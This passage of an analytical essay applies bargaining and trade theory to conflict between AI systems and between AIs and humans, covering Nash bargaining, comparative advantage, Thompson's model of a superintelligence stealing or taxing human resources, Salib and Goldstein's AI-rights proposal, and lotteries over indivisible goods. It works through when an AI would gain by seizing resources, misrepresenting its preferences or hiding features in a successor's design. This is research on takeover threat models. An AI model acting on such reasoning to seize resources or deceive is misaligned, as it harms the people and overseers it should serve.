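Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one party better off without making another worse off, it treats parties in identical positions alike, its result doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure its payoffs, and removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result. In the two-good example, it gives each side its favourite good, so each gains 0.5 over war.

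Complementary demands can protect the weaker party as well as the peace, at least if bargainers follow Nash's rule. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 80%, so that war is worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. With identical tastes, the Nash solution gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. With opposite tastes, it still gives each side 0.9. If A also took some of Y, B would lose nine times as much as A gained, and the Nash product would fall. The solution gives A part of Y only if A's chance of winning is above 90%. However, people in experiments have not followed Nash's rule consistently, and a stronger A might insist on more.

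An AI would have less reason to insist on better terms here than in a dispute over a single good. With war values of 0.4, A could gain at most about 0.06 by pressing B to the limit, while B would lose 0.5. The danger of miscoordination is smaller too. In Clifton's example, two AIs have each vowed to accept no less than 55%. They would have to fight over a single good, but here both could get a payoff of 0.55.

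### Compromise between different values

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies this reasoning to a race for the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, including all the suffering in it, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The winner gets everything, which each side values at 100, and the loser gets 0. With even chances, each side's expected value is 50. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those that matter least to the ecologists, and to keep some of every species. Each side might then get about 60 for certain, instead of an expected 50 from racing. This compromise is possible because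 the two sides value parts of wild nature differently.

Tomasik also works through an uneven case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so the race would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. On an assumed curve of possible compromises, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but the weaker side still gets much less than half of what it wants. Tomasik accepts that compromises have to be weighted by power, whether or not people think that is fair. The deal in the two-good example holds regardless of power because the two sides' tastes are almost perfectly opposed, which is not true of the ecologists and welfarists.

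The essay's AI example is a race between a paperclip maximiser and an AI that wants to create as many happy simulated minds as possible. The first needs planets for their iron and carbon, and the second needs stars to power its simulations, so they could trade planets for stars, as in the two-good example. This probably overstates the gain from trade, because a paperclip factory also needs power, so both AIs would have some use for stars.

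Tomasik identifies a case where compromise brings no gain of this kind. A paperclip maximiser with a two-thirds chance of winning and a staple maximiser with a one-third chance want the same matter for incompatible uses. If neither minds risk, the paperclip maximiser values a guaranteed two-thirds of the matter the same as a two-thirds chance of getting all of it, and the staple maximiser is likewise indifferent about its third. Their only reason to prefer the deal is to avoid the losses from fighting, which this comparison leaves out. But if someone can design a staple that holds paperclips inside it, the same steel serves both goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calls such things "hybrid goods". Its example is a society of blissful and wise beings, which might satisfy both people who value only bliss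 and people who mainly value wisdom. A hybrid lets agents gain even when they demand exactly the same resource, though two insatiable agents with very particular goals may not find one.

Ord calls this kind of exchange among people moral trade, meaning trade that differences in moral views make possible. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Trade can also help people who are directly opposed. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, their gifts largely cancel out, and both may prefer that all $2,000 goes to Oxfam. Two AIs that spend energy guarding against each other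 are in a similar position. If both cut their defences equally, neither would be weaker relative to the other, and both would have more energy for their goals.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc compares moral trade to issue linkage. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, he argues that moral trade works best among people with "pet issues", who feel strongly about one cause and hardly care about the causes of others. If trade were frictionless, a population in which everyone had a different pet issue could satisfy its members as fully as a population that agreed about everything. Political polarisation hinders this trade by bundling separate issues into a single contest between left and right, which leaves the two sides with little to exchange. AIs that need the same input similarly have little to exchange.

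Pelc also qualifies the case for variety by distinguishing personal tastes from moral causes. Someone who likes raspberries is better off if others prefer blueberries, but someone with a moral cause would rather everyone shared it. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't care who makes the paperclips is like the person with the cause. It can gain a great deal by trading with a theorem prover, but it would gain more if the theorem prover wanted paperclips too.

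### Satiable goals and increasing returns

The agents so far have always wanted more of their favourite good. If one agent can be satisfied with a limited amount, both can get nearly all they want even if they use the same resource. Forethought imagines a future in which most people would be content with a flourishing Milky Way, while a smaller group wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets a future close to the best it could imagine.

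The archivist and the paperclip maximiser, who share a thousand power stations, can make the same kind of bargain. Suppose the archivist has only a 10% chance of winning a war, and each side values the whole world at 1 and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The expected value of war is then 0 for the archivist and 0.8 for the maximiser. One station still satisfies the archivist almost completely, so the maximiser can avoid an expected loss of a fifth of the world's value by giving up a thousandth of it. A satiable agent can get a good bargain even when it is weak, because it asks for so little.

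Tomasik compares this to insurance. A person who wants one immortal copy of herself gains almost nothing extra from owning the universe, so a small but certain share is worth far more to her than a small chance of everything. Only one side has to prefer certainty this strongly. An insurance company doesn't mind the risk of a single house fire, but the homeowner does, so both can benefit from a policy.

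Satiety may not last as wealth grows. Forethought points out that people often have some wants that a modest amount of wealth satisfies and others that grow in proportion to their wealth. While they are poor, a compromise can give them most of what they want. Once they are rich, only the second kind of want remains unsatisfied, so they are harder to please. An archivist that used every spare station to make more copies of the archive would also become harder to please as its holdings grew.

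Two agents whose wants both grow in proportion to their resources usually have much less to gain from each other, and a similar outlook doesn't help. In Forethought's illustration, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods.

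Compromise is hardest between agents that value each additional unit of a resource more than the last. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and believes that the brain's value rises with the square of its size. Such an agent values half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather toss a coin for everything than split it evenly. If two such agents want the same matter and each has a war value of 0.4, each needs at least 63% of it to stay at peace, and they can't both have that much. Complementary demands would still help them. If each could get 90% of the way to its goal with resources that the other barely wanted, peace would be worth 0.9² = 0.81 to it, about twice its war value. Tomasik thinks agents of this type are rare.

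### When each side overestimates its strength

Private information can leave both sides too confident. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will not accept less in a deal. If their tastes are identical, this rules out peace, because the demands add up to 1.2 and there is only 1 to share. If their tastes are opposite, a deal can meet both demands, because each side can get 0.9. Fearon's two players were each sure of winning the 100 dollars, and so wanted at least 80. Even they could agree if they were dividing goods like X and Y, because each could get 90 dollars' worth.

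When the shared input, Z, carries 80% of the weight, the two sides can get at most 1.16 in total, just short of the 1.2 they demand, so a 70% estimate on both sides leads to war again. With this much overconfidence, peace is possible only if Z carries no more than 75% of the weight.

It is hard to say how often AIs will misjudge their strength. Fearon mentions that analysts with the same information can disagree about how a war would go because it is too complex to predict, although he does not count such disagreement as fully rational. AIs from different developers might disagree in the same way.

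Different tastes also make it less tempting to gamble. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether B would lose 0.1 or 0.4 by fighting, and it preferred a large demand with a 50% chance of war to a smaller, safe one. With opposite tastes, the safe demand gives A 0.96. The risky demand gives A 0.99 if B accepts and a war worth 0.4 if B refuses, an average of 0.69. A now strongly prefers the safe demand, because it loses very little by giving B what B needs. With identical tastes, A gambles whenever it is more than 40% sure that B would lose 0.4 by fighting. With opposite tastes it would need to be more than 94% sure, and with the shared input about 61%. Here a wider bargaining range makes war rarer, as the third premise of the argument for peace requires.

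Fey and Ramsay prove a more general result in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. Most models of bargaining before a war assume a particular procedure, such as one side making a single offer, and a different procedure can give a different answer. Fey and Ramsay's results instead cover every procedure in which either side can reject any settlement and fight. They rely on the revelation principle, which says that the parties could reach the outcome of any negotiation by each reporting what it knows to a mediator, under rules that give neither a reason to lie. So if no honest procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

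If the parties are uncertain only about how much war would harm each other, some bargaining procedures guarantee peace, but what each side gets must not depend on what it reports about its own expected harm. If they are uncertain about each other's strength and war would do little enough harm, every procedure leaves some risk of war. A's hidden strength affects B's prospects in a war, and B may infer that strength from the terms A offers. A generous offer may convince B that A is weak and that B would do better by fighting.

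This result applies when the losses from war are small compared with what the parties are fighting over, and AIs with complementary demands have relatively little to fight over. In the two-good example, they could agree that each takes its favourite good without either having to report its strength. Neither would gain by fighting, however confident it was of winning. If their tastes were identical, an even split would fail once one side believed its chance of winning was above 60%.

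### When each side hides what it wants

For each party to take its favourite good, the parties must know which good each prefers, and an AI can lie about that too. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner, a procedure for dividing goods between two parties that people have used in divorce settlements. Each party spreads 100 points over the goods, and each good goes first to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total, by its own points, then hands over goods or parts of goods until the totals are equal, starting with the good that the two value most similarly. If both are honest, no other division would be better for one party without being worse for the other, and neither would prefer the other's share. Aziz and colleagues report that the agreement between Israel and Egypt at Camp David was very close to what the procedure would have produced.

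In the two-good example, honest reports give A and B their favourites and 0.90 each. Suppose instead that A puts 50 points on each good. A still gets X and B still gets Y, but B now leads by 90 to 50 on declared points and has to give A two-sevenths of Y to even the totals. A's true payoff rises to about 0.93 and B's falls to about 0.64. If both tell this lie, every good is tied. With ties broken at random, each is equally likely to get either good and so expects only 0.5, which removes the whole gain from their different tastes. Neither would have reason to stick to the lie, though, because if either shifted its points slightly towards its true values, each good would go to the party that values it more and both would get about 0.9.

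A gains most from lying when it copies B's points almost exactly, which gives A about 0.94 and B 0.50. To do this, A must know B's tastes precisely. If A overshoots and puts 95 points on Y against B's 90, it wins the good it doesn't want, has to hand over nearly half of it, and ends up with about 0.05. Aziz and colleagues study parties that know each other's tastes and lie as well as they can. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, there are stable pairs of reports, and the resulting divisions waste nothing and preserve at least three quarters of the total value that honest reports would produce. A party that tells the truth always gets at least half of what it wants, whatever the other does.

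With war values of 0.4, that guarantee is enough to keep the peace. A's lie takes something from B, but B would still lose more by fighting. If B believed it had a 70% chance of winning, its war value would be 0.6, and it would no longer accept a payoff of 0.5. Adjusted Winner treats both parties as equals, so it protects least well when one of them is, or thinks it is, much stronger.

No better procedure can remove the problem entirely. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more, then no voluntary procedure can make the sale happen in every case where it would benefit both, unless an outsider adds money. The buyer has a reason to understate the good's value, and the seller has a reason to overstate it. To make honesty worthwhile for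 both, a procedure would have to give each of them roughly the whole gain from the sale, which adds up to twice the gain available. However, Fey and Ramsay note that if both parties know that trade will benefit them, a procedure can ensure that it always takes place.

Suppose A and B have peacefully split both goods in half and are considering swapping A's half of Y for B's half of X. If everyone knows that their tastes are opposite, they swap, and each moves from 0.5 to 0.9. If A suspects that B may also prefer X, neither can be sure that a swap would help both, and each has a reason to seem reluctant to get better terms. Some useful swaps will then fail, leaving each side with 0.5, which is still more than war would give them. Hidden tastes therefore reduce the gains from trade but do not endanger peace as long as both sides prefer the even split to war. They become dangerous when both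 sides are also overconfident. If each expects 0.6 from a war, the even split is no longer enough, and they must find the swap to avoid a fight.

A cruder procedure can do better in this example. Each side names its favourite good. If they name different goods, each takes the one it named, and if they name the same good, they split everything in half. A then does best by naming its true favourite, whatever B does. If B names Y, A gets 0.9 by naming X and only 0.5 by naming Y. If B names X, A gets 0.5 by naming X and only 0.1 by naming Y. The drawback is that the procedure ignores how strongly each side prefers its favourite. If both prefer X but A prefers it much more, the procedure misses a trade that would help them both, as one would expect from the theorem.

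A better solution would be for AIs to prove what they want. If A could prove that it values the goods equally, it would readily do so if that were true, and B could take a refusal as a sign that A's preferences were more lopsided than it claimed. Proving preferences would also be less dangerous than proving strength. Japan could not explain how it meant to beat Russia without spoiling its plan, but an AI that reveals a preference for land over energy gives away no plan of attack. But it does weaken its bargaining position and show a rival what to threaten.

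Clifton's suggestion that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other would suit this purpose well, since the copies would need to report only a few weights. But B would have to be sure that it was inspecting a copy of the real A, and that A would not change its goals afterwards. B would also have to know how to read A's goals, and a trained AI may not have a list of them that an inspector can look up. If B infers A's goals from A's choices, as *Utility Engineering* did with language models, A can make choices meant to mislead B. This could waste a lot of A's resources if B watched how A used them. To keep up the claim that it valued Y as much as X, A would have to keep investing in Y even though it hardly wanted it.

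Forethought expects superintelligent AIs to be able to write "iron-clad contracts" and to find mutually beneficial deals with very little effort. That would help each party trust the other's promises, but it would not settle what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is trust about what a party would have done without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not be certain of that. Similarly, an AI could ask for payment to stay off land that it never meant to use, and the other AI would then have paid for nothing even if the contract was perfectly enforceable.

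## Comparative advantage and the choice between trade and seizure

In the last section, A and B gained from exchange because they wanted different things. Two parties that want the same things can also gain if they differ in what they can make, even if one of them is better at making everything. The reason is comparative advantage, which is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than another party would. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It now comes up often in arguments about AI because it seems to show that even a very capable AI would have a use for less capable parties.

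Suppose A and B each have 120 units of energy a day, and each wants as many machines as possible. A machine needs one chip and one steel frame. A uses less energy than B to make either part.

| | Energy per chip | Energy per frame | Chips forgone for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | ⅔ |

Working alone, A builds 40 machines a day and B builds 12. But A gives up two chips for every frame it makes, while B gives up only two-thirds of a chip, so B has the comparative advantage in frames. Suppose they trade frames for chips at one for one. B makes only frames, 30 a day, and trades 15 of them for 15 chips. A makes 60 chips and 30 frames. After the trade, A has parts for 45 machines and B has parts for 15, so both have gained.

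This gain doesn't depend on complementary demands, since A and B want the same machines. The theorem prover and the wetland restorer, by contrast, gained from a swap although neither made anything. Two AIs could have one of these sources of gain, both, or neither.

Being worse at everything does not by itself give B a comparative advantage. If B needed 6 units of energy for a chip and 12 for a frame, it would give up two chips per frame, just as A does, and they would have no reason to trade. The same is true of two AIs with identical technology. Since software is easy to copy, differences in skill between AIs may not last long. If B copied A's methods, it could build 40 machines a day by itself, which would leave it much better off but remove the gains from trade.

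### When seizure pays more than trade

Ricardo's theorem compares trade with no trade. It assumes that each party keeps its own energy, land and equipment, and that the worst either can do to the other is refuse to trade. If A can take B's energy, it could use all 240 units to build 80 machines a day, compared with 45 if it trades.

Whether A would try depends on its war value. Let $M$ be what A could make with both sides' inputs and $T$ what it makes by trading, with $p$ and $c$ again standing for its chance of winning and its cost of fighting. If the loser is left with nothing, seizure beats trade when

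$$pM - c > T.$$

Suppose A loses the equivalent of 10 machines a day by fighting. If trade were impossible, A would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 62.5%. The option to trade raises that threshold to about 69%. This protects B a little, but A would still be tempted to fight because B's energy is worth so much more to A than B's frames are.

A and B could do better than either trade or war. If B stopped manufacturing and leased its energy to A in return for half the machines A made with it, A would have 60 machines and B would have 20. A would then fight only if its chance of winning was above 87.5%, although a strong A might demand more than half of those machines. B gains from this deal because it owns energy that A can use, and its skill at making frames plays no part. The standard version of Ricardo's theorem does not cover such deals, because it assumes that finished goods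 can cross borders but labour and other inputs cannot.

The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more lopsided example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. Trying to take that energy would be worth as much to the AI as the trade even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, provided that the AI lost nothing but the trade if it failed.

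The essay adds that countries are rarely in this position. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and most of what a conqueror gains is people and infrastructure. Winning over the people and rebuilding the infrastructure takes time and effort. This may be less of an obstacle for AIs, since an AI that captured a rival's data centre could perhaps run its own software there almost at once.

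### Sunlight and horses

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the best-known objection to relying on comparative advantage. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he is answering people who expect powerful AIs to leave the Earth alone because space is so large. The Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. The small size of the loss does not give Arnault a reason to hand over the money.

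People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky replies that this is like trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Even if Arnault wanted the biscuit that much, he would not pay $77 if he could get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He accepts Ricardo's theorem but points out that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as the labour of the people who lived on it.

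The argument is strong against parties who cannot impose losses on an attacker. If they can, the tiny fraction of sunlight at stake favours peace, because an AI that stood to gain 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income should not accept more than about a one in two billion chance of losing everything to get it. If a rival AI cared about the Earth and could defend it even slightly, taking the sunlight might not be worthwhile. Rival AIs could not count on the same protection for themselves, because they would hold much larger shares. If two AIs each collected half of the Sun's energy, either could double its income by winning a war.

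Yudkowsky's other example is horses, which were sent to glue factories when cars arrived, despite comparative advantage. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to under 5 million by the late 1950s. Some readers later objected that horses had never been trading partners. A horse could not refuse work or own land or earnings, and its owner decided whether to keep it, so Ricardo's theorem never applied to it.

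Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on, so even a horse that owned itself might have starved. In the machine example, trade raises B's output from 12 machines a day to 15. If B needed the value of 16 machines a day to keep its equipment running, it would gain from trade and still have to shut down. A weaker AI might be in this position, since it would have to pay for chips and electricity that stronger AIs could use more profitably.

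### What could restrain a stronger AI

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that does not care about human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing unless something reduces the gain from theft. Thompson considers four restraints, starting with the one best for humans.

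If humans can punish theft, the AI has to consider whether they would. They will if punishing the theft leaves them better off than letting it pass, and in that case the AI foresees the punishment and buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

In the next case the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and humans can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can steal everything now and drive producers away, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let $S$ be what it gets from stealing everything once, $s$ what it gets in each later period after producers have left, and $T$ what it gets in every period by skimming. If it values the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one, it skims when

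$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

If stealing brings in 10 in the first period and 2 in each later period, while skimming brings in 6 in every period, the AI skims as long as it values gains in the next period at least half as much as gains in this one.

Thompson then supposes that the AI's rivals are gone or that they collude. Humans now have nowhere else to go, but the same calculation applies because people who expect to lose everything produce less. A patient AI therefore taxes them instead of robbing them, and Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In both cases, though, the AI never buys anything, because taking some of the zinc always gains it more than trading for it. Humans avoid ruin but get nothing in return for what they lose. As in Mohseni's model of unequal bargaining, they could be at peace and still be worse off than if they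 had never met the AI.

In the last case the AI has only one opportunity to steal, so it has no interest in what humans produce later. Humans can respond by producing only enough zinc for their own needs, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, which means its lack of a long-term stake can lead back to trade. If it is unwilling to wait, humans are left with bare subsistence.

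These restraints depend on the AI wanting something that the weaker side keeps making. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage, since a superintelligence may have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc. But if it can take over the mine and run it with few resources, the weaker side's refusal to work is a weak threat. In the machine example, if B stopped making frames, A would lose the five extra machines it gets from trade, but A could make 40 more by taking B's energy.

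The case with rivals also assumes that AIs of equal strength cannot steal from each other, so it cannot explain why they would be at peace. It does suggest how a weaker AI might fare among them. Such an AI could flee more easily than a zinc producer by copying itself to a rival's computers, but it would have to leave its power stations behind.

### Contracts and repeated trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law-review article, proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. At present an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete it or take whatever it earns. The article argues that this legal status would put humans and a capable AI with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma. In its illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets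 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such exchange is worth 3 to each side and that the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. They contrast this with a bare right not to be deleted. Because that right helps AIs only at humans' expense, AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

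The calculation treats a distant exchange as equal in value to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more. With these numbers, trade can keep the peace only if the discount from one exchange to the next is below 0.06%. This condition would be easier to meet if exchanges were frequent, or if they were large compared with what an attacker could seize.

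Even with no discounting, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but hope that granting rights would also show AIs that humans intend to cooperate. Among AIs, the same scheme would need courts whose judgments every AI had reason to obey.

The proposal covers only AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humans but would run a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that humans can easily control and AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They admit that a moderately powerful AI might use its property to become powerful enough to reliably overpower humanity, and suggest making its rights conditional on not building up its capacity to do harm.

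They argue, however, that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could attack with few losses, partly because the losing side can destroy what the winner wants. Humans might, for instance, build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In the machine example, suppose B could wreck its own energy supply before A captured it. A would be left with its original 40 machines a day, minus whatever it lost in the fighting. It would do better to trade and get 45, even if it was certain to win.

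Salib and Goldstein also discuss when an AI that is better than humans at everything would still find it worthwhile to trade with them. Such an AI could copy itself, so it would not be short of time. It would more likely be short of chips or energy. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If chips are scarce, it can hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in energy, because people do not need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, this trade is not worthwhile, because people need energy too and the AI can do the same work with less of it.

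Weaker AIs are worse placed than people in this respect. All AIs need both chips and electricity, so a weaker AI uses some of whichever input a stronger AI is short of. These shared needs therefore weaken the argument that comparative advantage makes peace more likely, just as they reduce the gains from complementary demands.

### When power is hard to delegate

An AI that wants to seize resources may first have to build the means to do it. The economist Joshua Gans (2017) suggests in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this could hold it back. His model is a "jungle economy", in which nobody trades and the strong take from the weak. A paperclip maximiser starts with no strength but can invest resources in gaining it. If every increase in strength lets it take more resources than the increase required, it ends up taking everything.

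Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs one that specialises in gaining power. The AI therefore faces the same problem as humans who build an AI. The new AI would have a different goal from its maker, want more resources than its maker could spare, and become stronger than its maker. The paperclip maximiser could lose everything if it switched on such an AI, so it chooses not to.

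The argument depends on how hard it is for one AI to give another the right goal. If the paperclip maximiser could build a delegate that also cared only about paperclips, the delegate would pose no threat to it. Thompson deliberately studies this harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control its subordinates. Rivalry could also weaken the restraint that Gans describes, because an AI that refuses to create a dangerous delegate would still be at risk from a neighbour that created one and succeeded.

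### Trade when property is insecure

Trade can also give the parties more to fight over. *Guns, Butter, and Openness* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2001) models two countries that dispute land containing oil. Each country divides its labour between making butter and guns, and the more guns it has relative to its rival, the more of the oil it gets. The countries do not go to war in this model, but the guns are a waste because both countries would be better off splitting the oil evenly without them.

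Suppose that each country has 90 workers, each of whom can make one unit of guns or butter, and that the land holds 120 barrels of oil. Each country's welfare is the square root of the product of its oil and butter. Without trade, each assigns 30 workers to guns and ends up with 60 barrels of oil and 60 units of butter, for a welfare of 60. A barrel is then worth one unit of butter. Now suppose that both countries can trade on a world market whose prices they are too small to influence. The outcome then depends on the world price of oil.

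| Price of a barrel, in butter | Workers making guns in each country | Welfare of each country |
|---|---|---|
| No trade (worth 1) | 30 | 60 |
| ½ | 15 | 74 |
| 2 | 60 | 53 |

If the world price of oil is high, capturing oil to sell pays better than making butter. Both countries then double their spending on guns, which costs them more than they gain from trade. If the price is low, making butter pays better, so they arm less and also gain from trade. With these numbers, an oil price between 1 and 4 leaves both countries worse off than they would be without trade. By the time the price reaches 4, everyone is already making guns, so a further rise only increases what their oil will buy.

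*Trade and Insecure Resources* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2013) confirms that the cost of extra arms can outweigh the gains from trade for one or all of the rivals. It also finds that free trade is always an equilibrium, so a country that would prefer a world without trade may still have no reason to be the only one to stop trading. For AIs, the contested resource might be a site with cheap power. If a new market let them sell computing time at a high price, they would have more reason to arm themselves to fight over the site, even if neither had much use for the computing time.

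Trade creates a difficulty for the argument from complementary demands, because it can give both sides a reason to fight over a good that only one of them has much use for. In the example with goods X and Y, A had little reason to fight for Y because it had little use for it. Suppose that each side already holds half of X and they are disputing Y. If A had to keep Y, it would be worth only 0.1 to A. If A could trade, it could offer B about an eighteenth of Y for B's half of X, and B values Y so highly that it would be just willing to accept. Winning Y would then be worth up to 0.54 to A. *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) shows that when rivals expect to trade, the cost of enforcing their claims can rise so much that both would prefer a limited settlement with no exchange. The simple deal in which A takes X and B takes Y avoids this problem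 if they can settle who owns what before either starts to arm.

Trade may also change the balance of power. In the machine example, trade raised B's output by a quarter and A's by only an eighth. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) find that a country may refuse to trade with a much poorer rival because the rival would spend part of its gains on arms. They also find that refusal is more likely when future conflict is more probable. A strong AI that expected to fight a weaker one later might refuse a profitable trade for the same reason.

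## Indivisible goods, goals about the whole world, and threats

A and B could divide goods X and Y in any proportion, so they could always adjust a deal until it suited them both. They can't do this with an indivisible good, which loses most of its value if they split or share it. In the classic example, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half.

A good can also be indivisible only because the parties refuse to divide it. The political scientist Ron Hassner thinks that believers often see sacred places this way, and that negotiation cannot settle conflicts over them. Hayden (2018), in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, objects that Hindus and Muslims in India, and Muslims and Christians in formerly Ottoman lands, have shared holy places for long periods. The anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts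 that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible but argues that sacred land is not, because believers hold sacred an idea of the land, whose borders need not match those on the ground. From 1972 Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over Gaza's governance in 1993 and removed the last settlers in 2005.

In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), the political scientist Stacie Goddard traces indivisibility to bargaining. Leaders justify their claims in ways that win them support, and some justifications prevent them from accepting that the other side has a legitimate claim. Goddard argues that Ulster became indivisible as politicians competed for support over Irish self-rule, and that this outcome was not inevitable. Monica Duffy Toft, in a passage that Sosis quotes, answers this kind of argument by saying that the origin of an indivisible good matters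 little unless people can easily undo what they have constructed.

AIs could dispute goods of both kinds. Sole command of the world's weapons is hard to split, because an AI that commands half of them does not have half of what it wanted. Two AIs could agree that neither may use force without the other's consent. That might satisfy an AI that wanted command only for its own safety, but not one that wanted to overrule everybody else. The choice of which system designs the next generation of AIs raises a similar difficulty. Two AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement Clifton calls a "value handshake". But if only one AI designs the successor, the other has to trust it not to hide anything in the design.

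An AI might also refuse to divide something that is easy to divide, such as computing power. For example, developers could train an AI never to give up control of a data centre, and it would then treat each data centre much as a believer treats a shrine. By Toft's reasoning, how much this matters depends on whether the developers or the AI itself could later change the rule.

### Drawing lots

Suppose A and B dispute one indivisible prize, which each values at 1. If each has an even chance of winning a war and loses 0.1 by fighting, war is again worth 0.4 to each. If one of them takes the prize, the other gets 0 and would rather fight. But a fair lottery for the prize is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to war.

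Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that there is always a lottery both parties would prefer to fighting over an indivisible good if they agree about their chances of winning. A war over such a good works like a lottery, except that fighting destroys some of the value. If the parties draw lots with the same odds instead, each has the same chance of getting the good as it would in a war, and none of the value is destroyed. For the same reason, two firms in a contract dispute would rather go to arbitration than to court if each firm's chances are about the same in both.

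The argument also applies to parties that like risk. Tomasik's agents, which value half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, could not agree on a split. They could still toss a coin for everything, which would be worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.4 for war.

After the draw, the loser has nothing, but it can still start a war and expect 0.4. If it does, the winner's expected payoff also falls to 0.4, and the lottery has only delayed the fight. Arbitration has the same weakness if the losing firm can still go to court. Powell concludes that indivisibility is fundamentally a commitment problem, because there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, and they fight only because they cannot rely on each other to honour it. Powell therefore recognises two rational causes of war, private information and commitment problems, where Fearon identified three.

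The loser would accept the result if it no longer had much chance of winning a war. If fighting reduces a party's payoff by 0.1, a party with a 10% chance or less of winning gains nothing by fighting. A and B could hand their weapons to a third party before the draw, with instructions to give them all to the winner. If the prize is command of all weapons, the winner is safe once it takes command, and the danger comes during the handover.

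Clifton still lists indivisibility as a separate cause of conflict, for parties that can make binding promises but cannot randomise. AIs are unlikely to be in this position, because the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin over the telephone.

Disagreement about the odds is a more serious problem. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war, and no lottery can give both of them a 60% chance of the prize. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that even parties that could make perfectly reliable promises to abide by any lottery might fail to choose one, because they disagree about what would happen without it.

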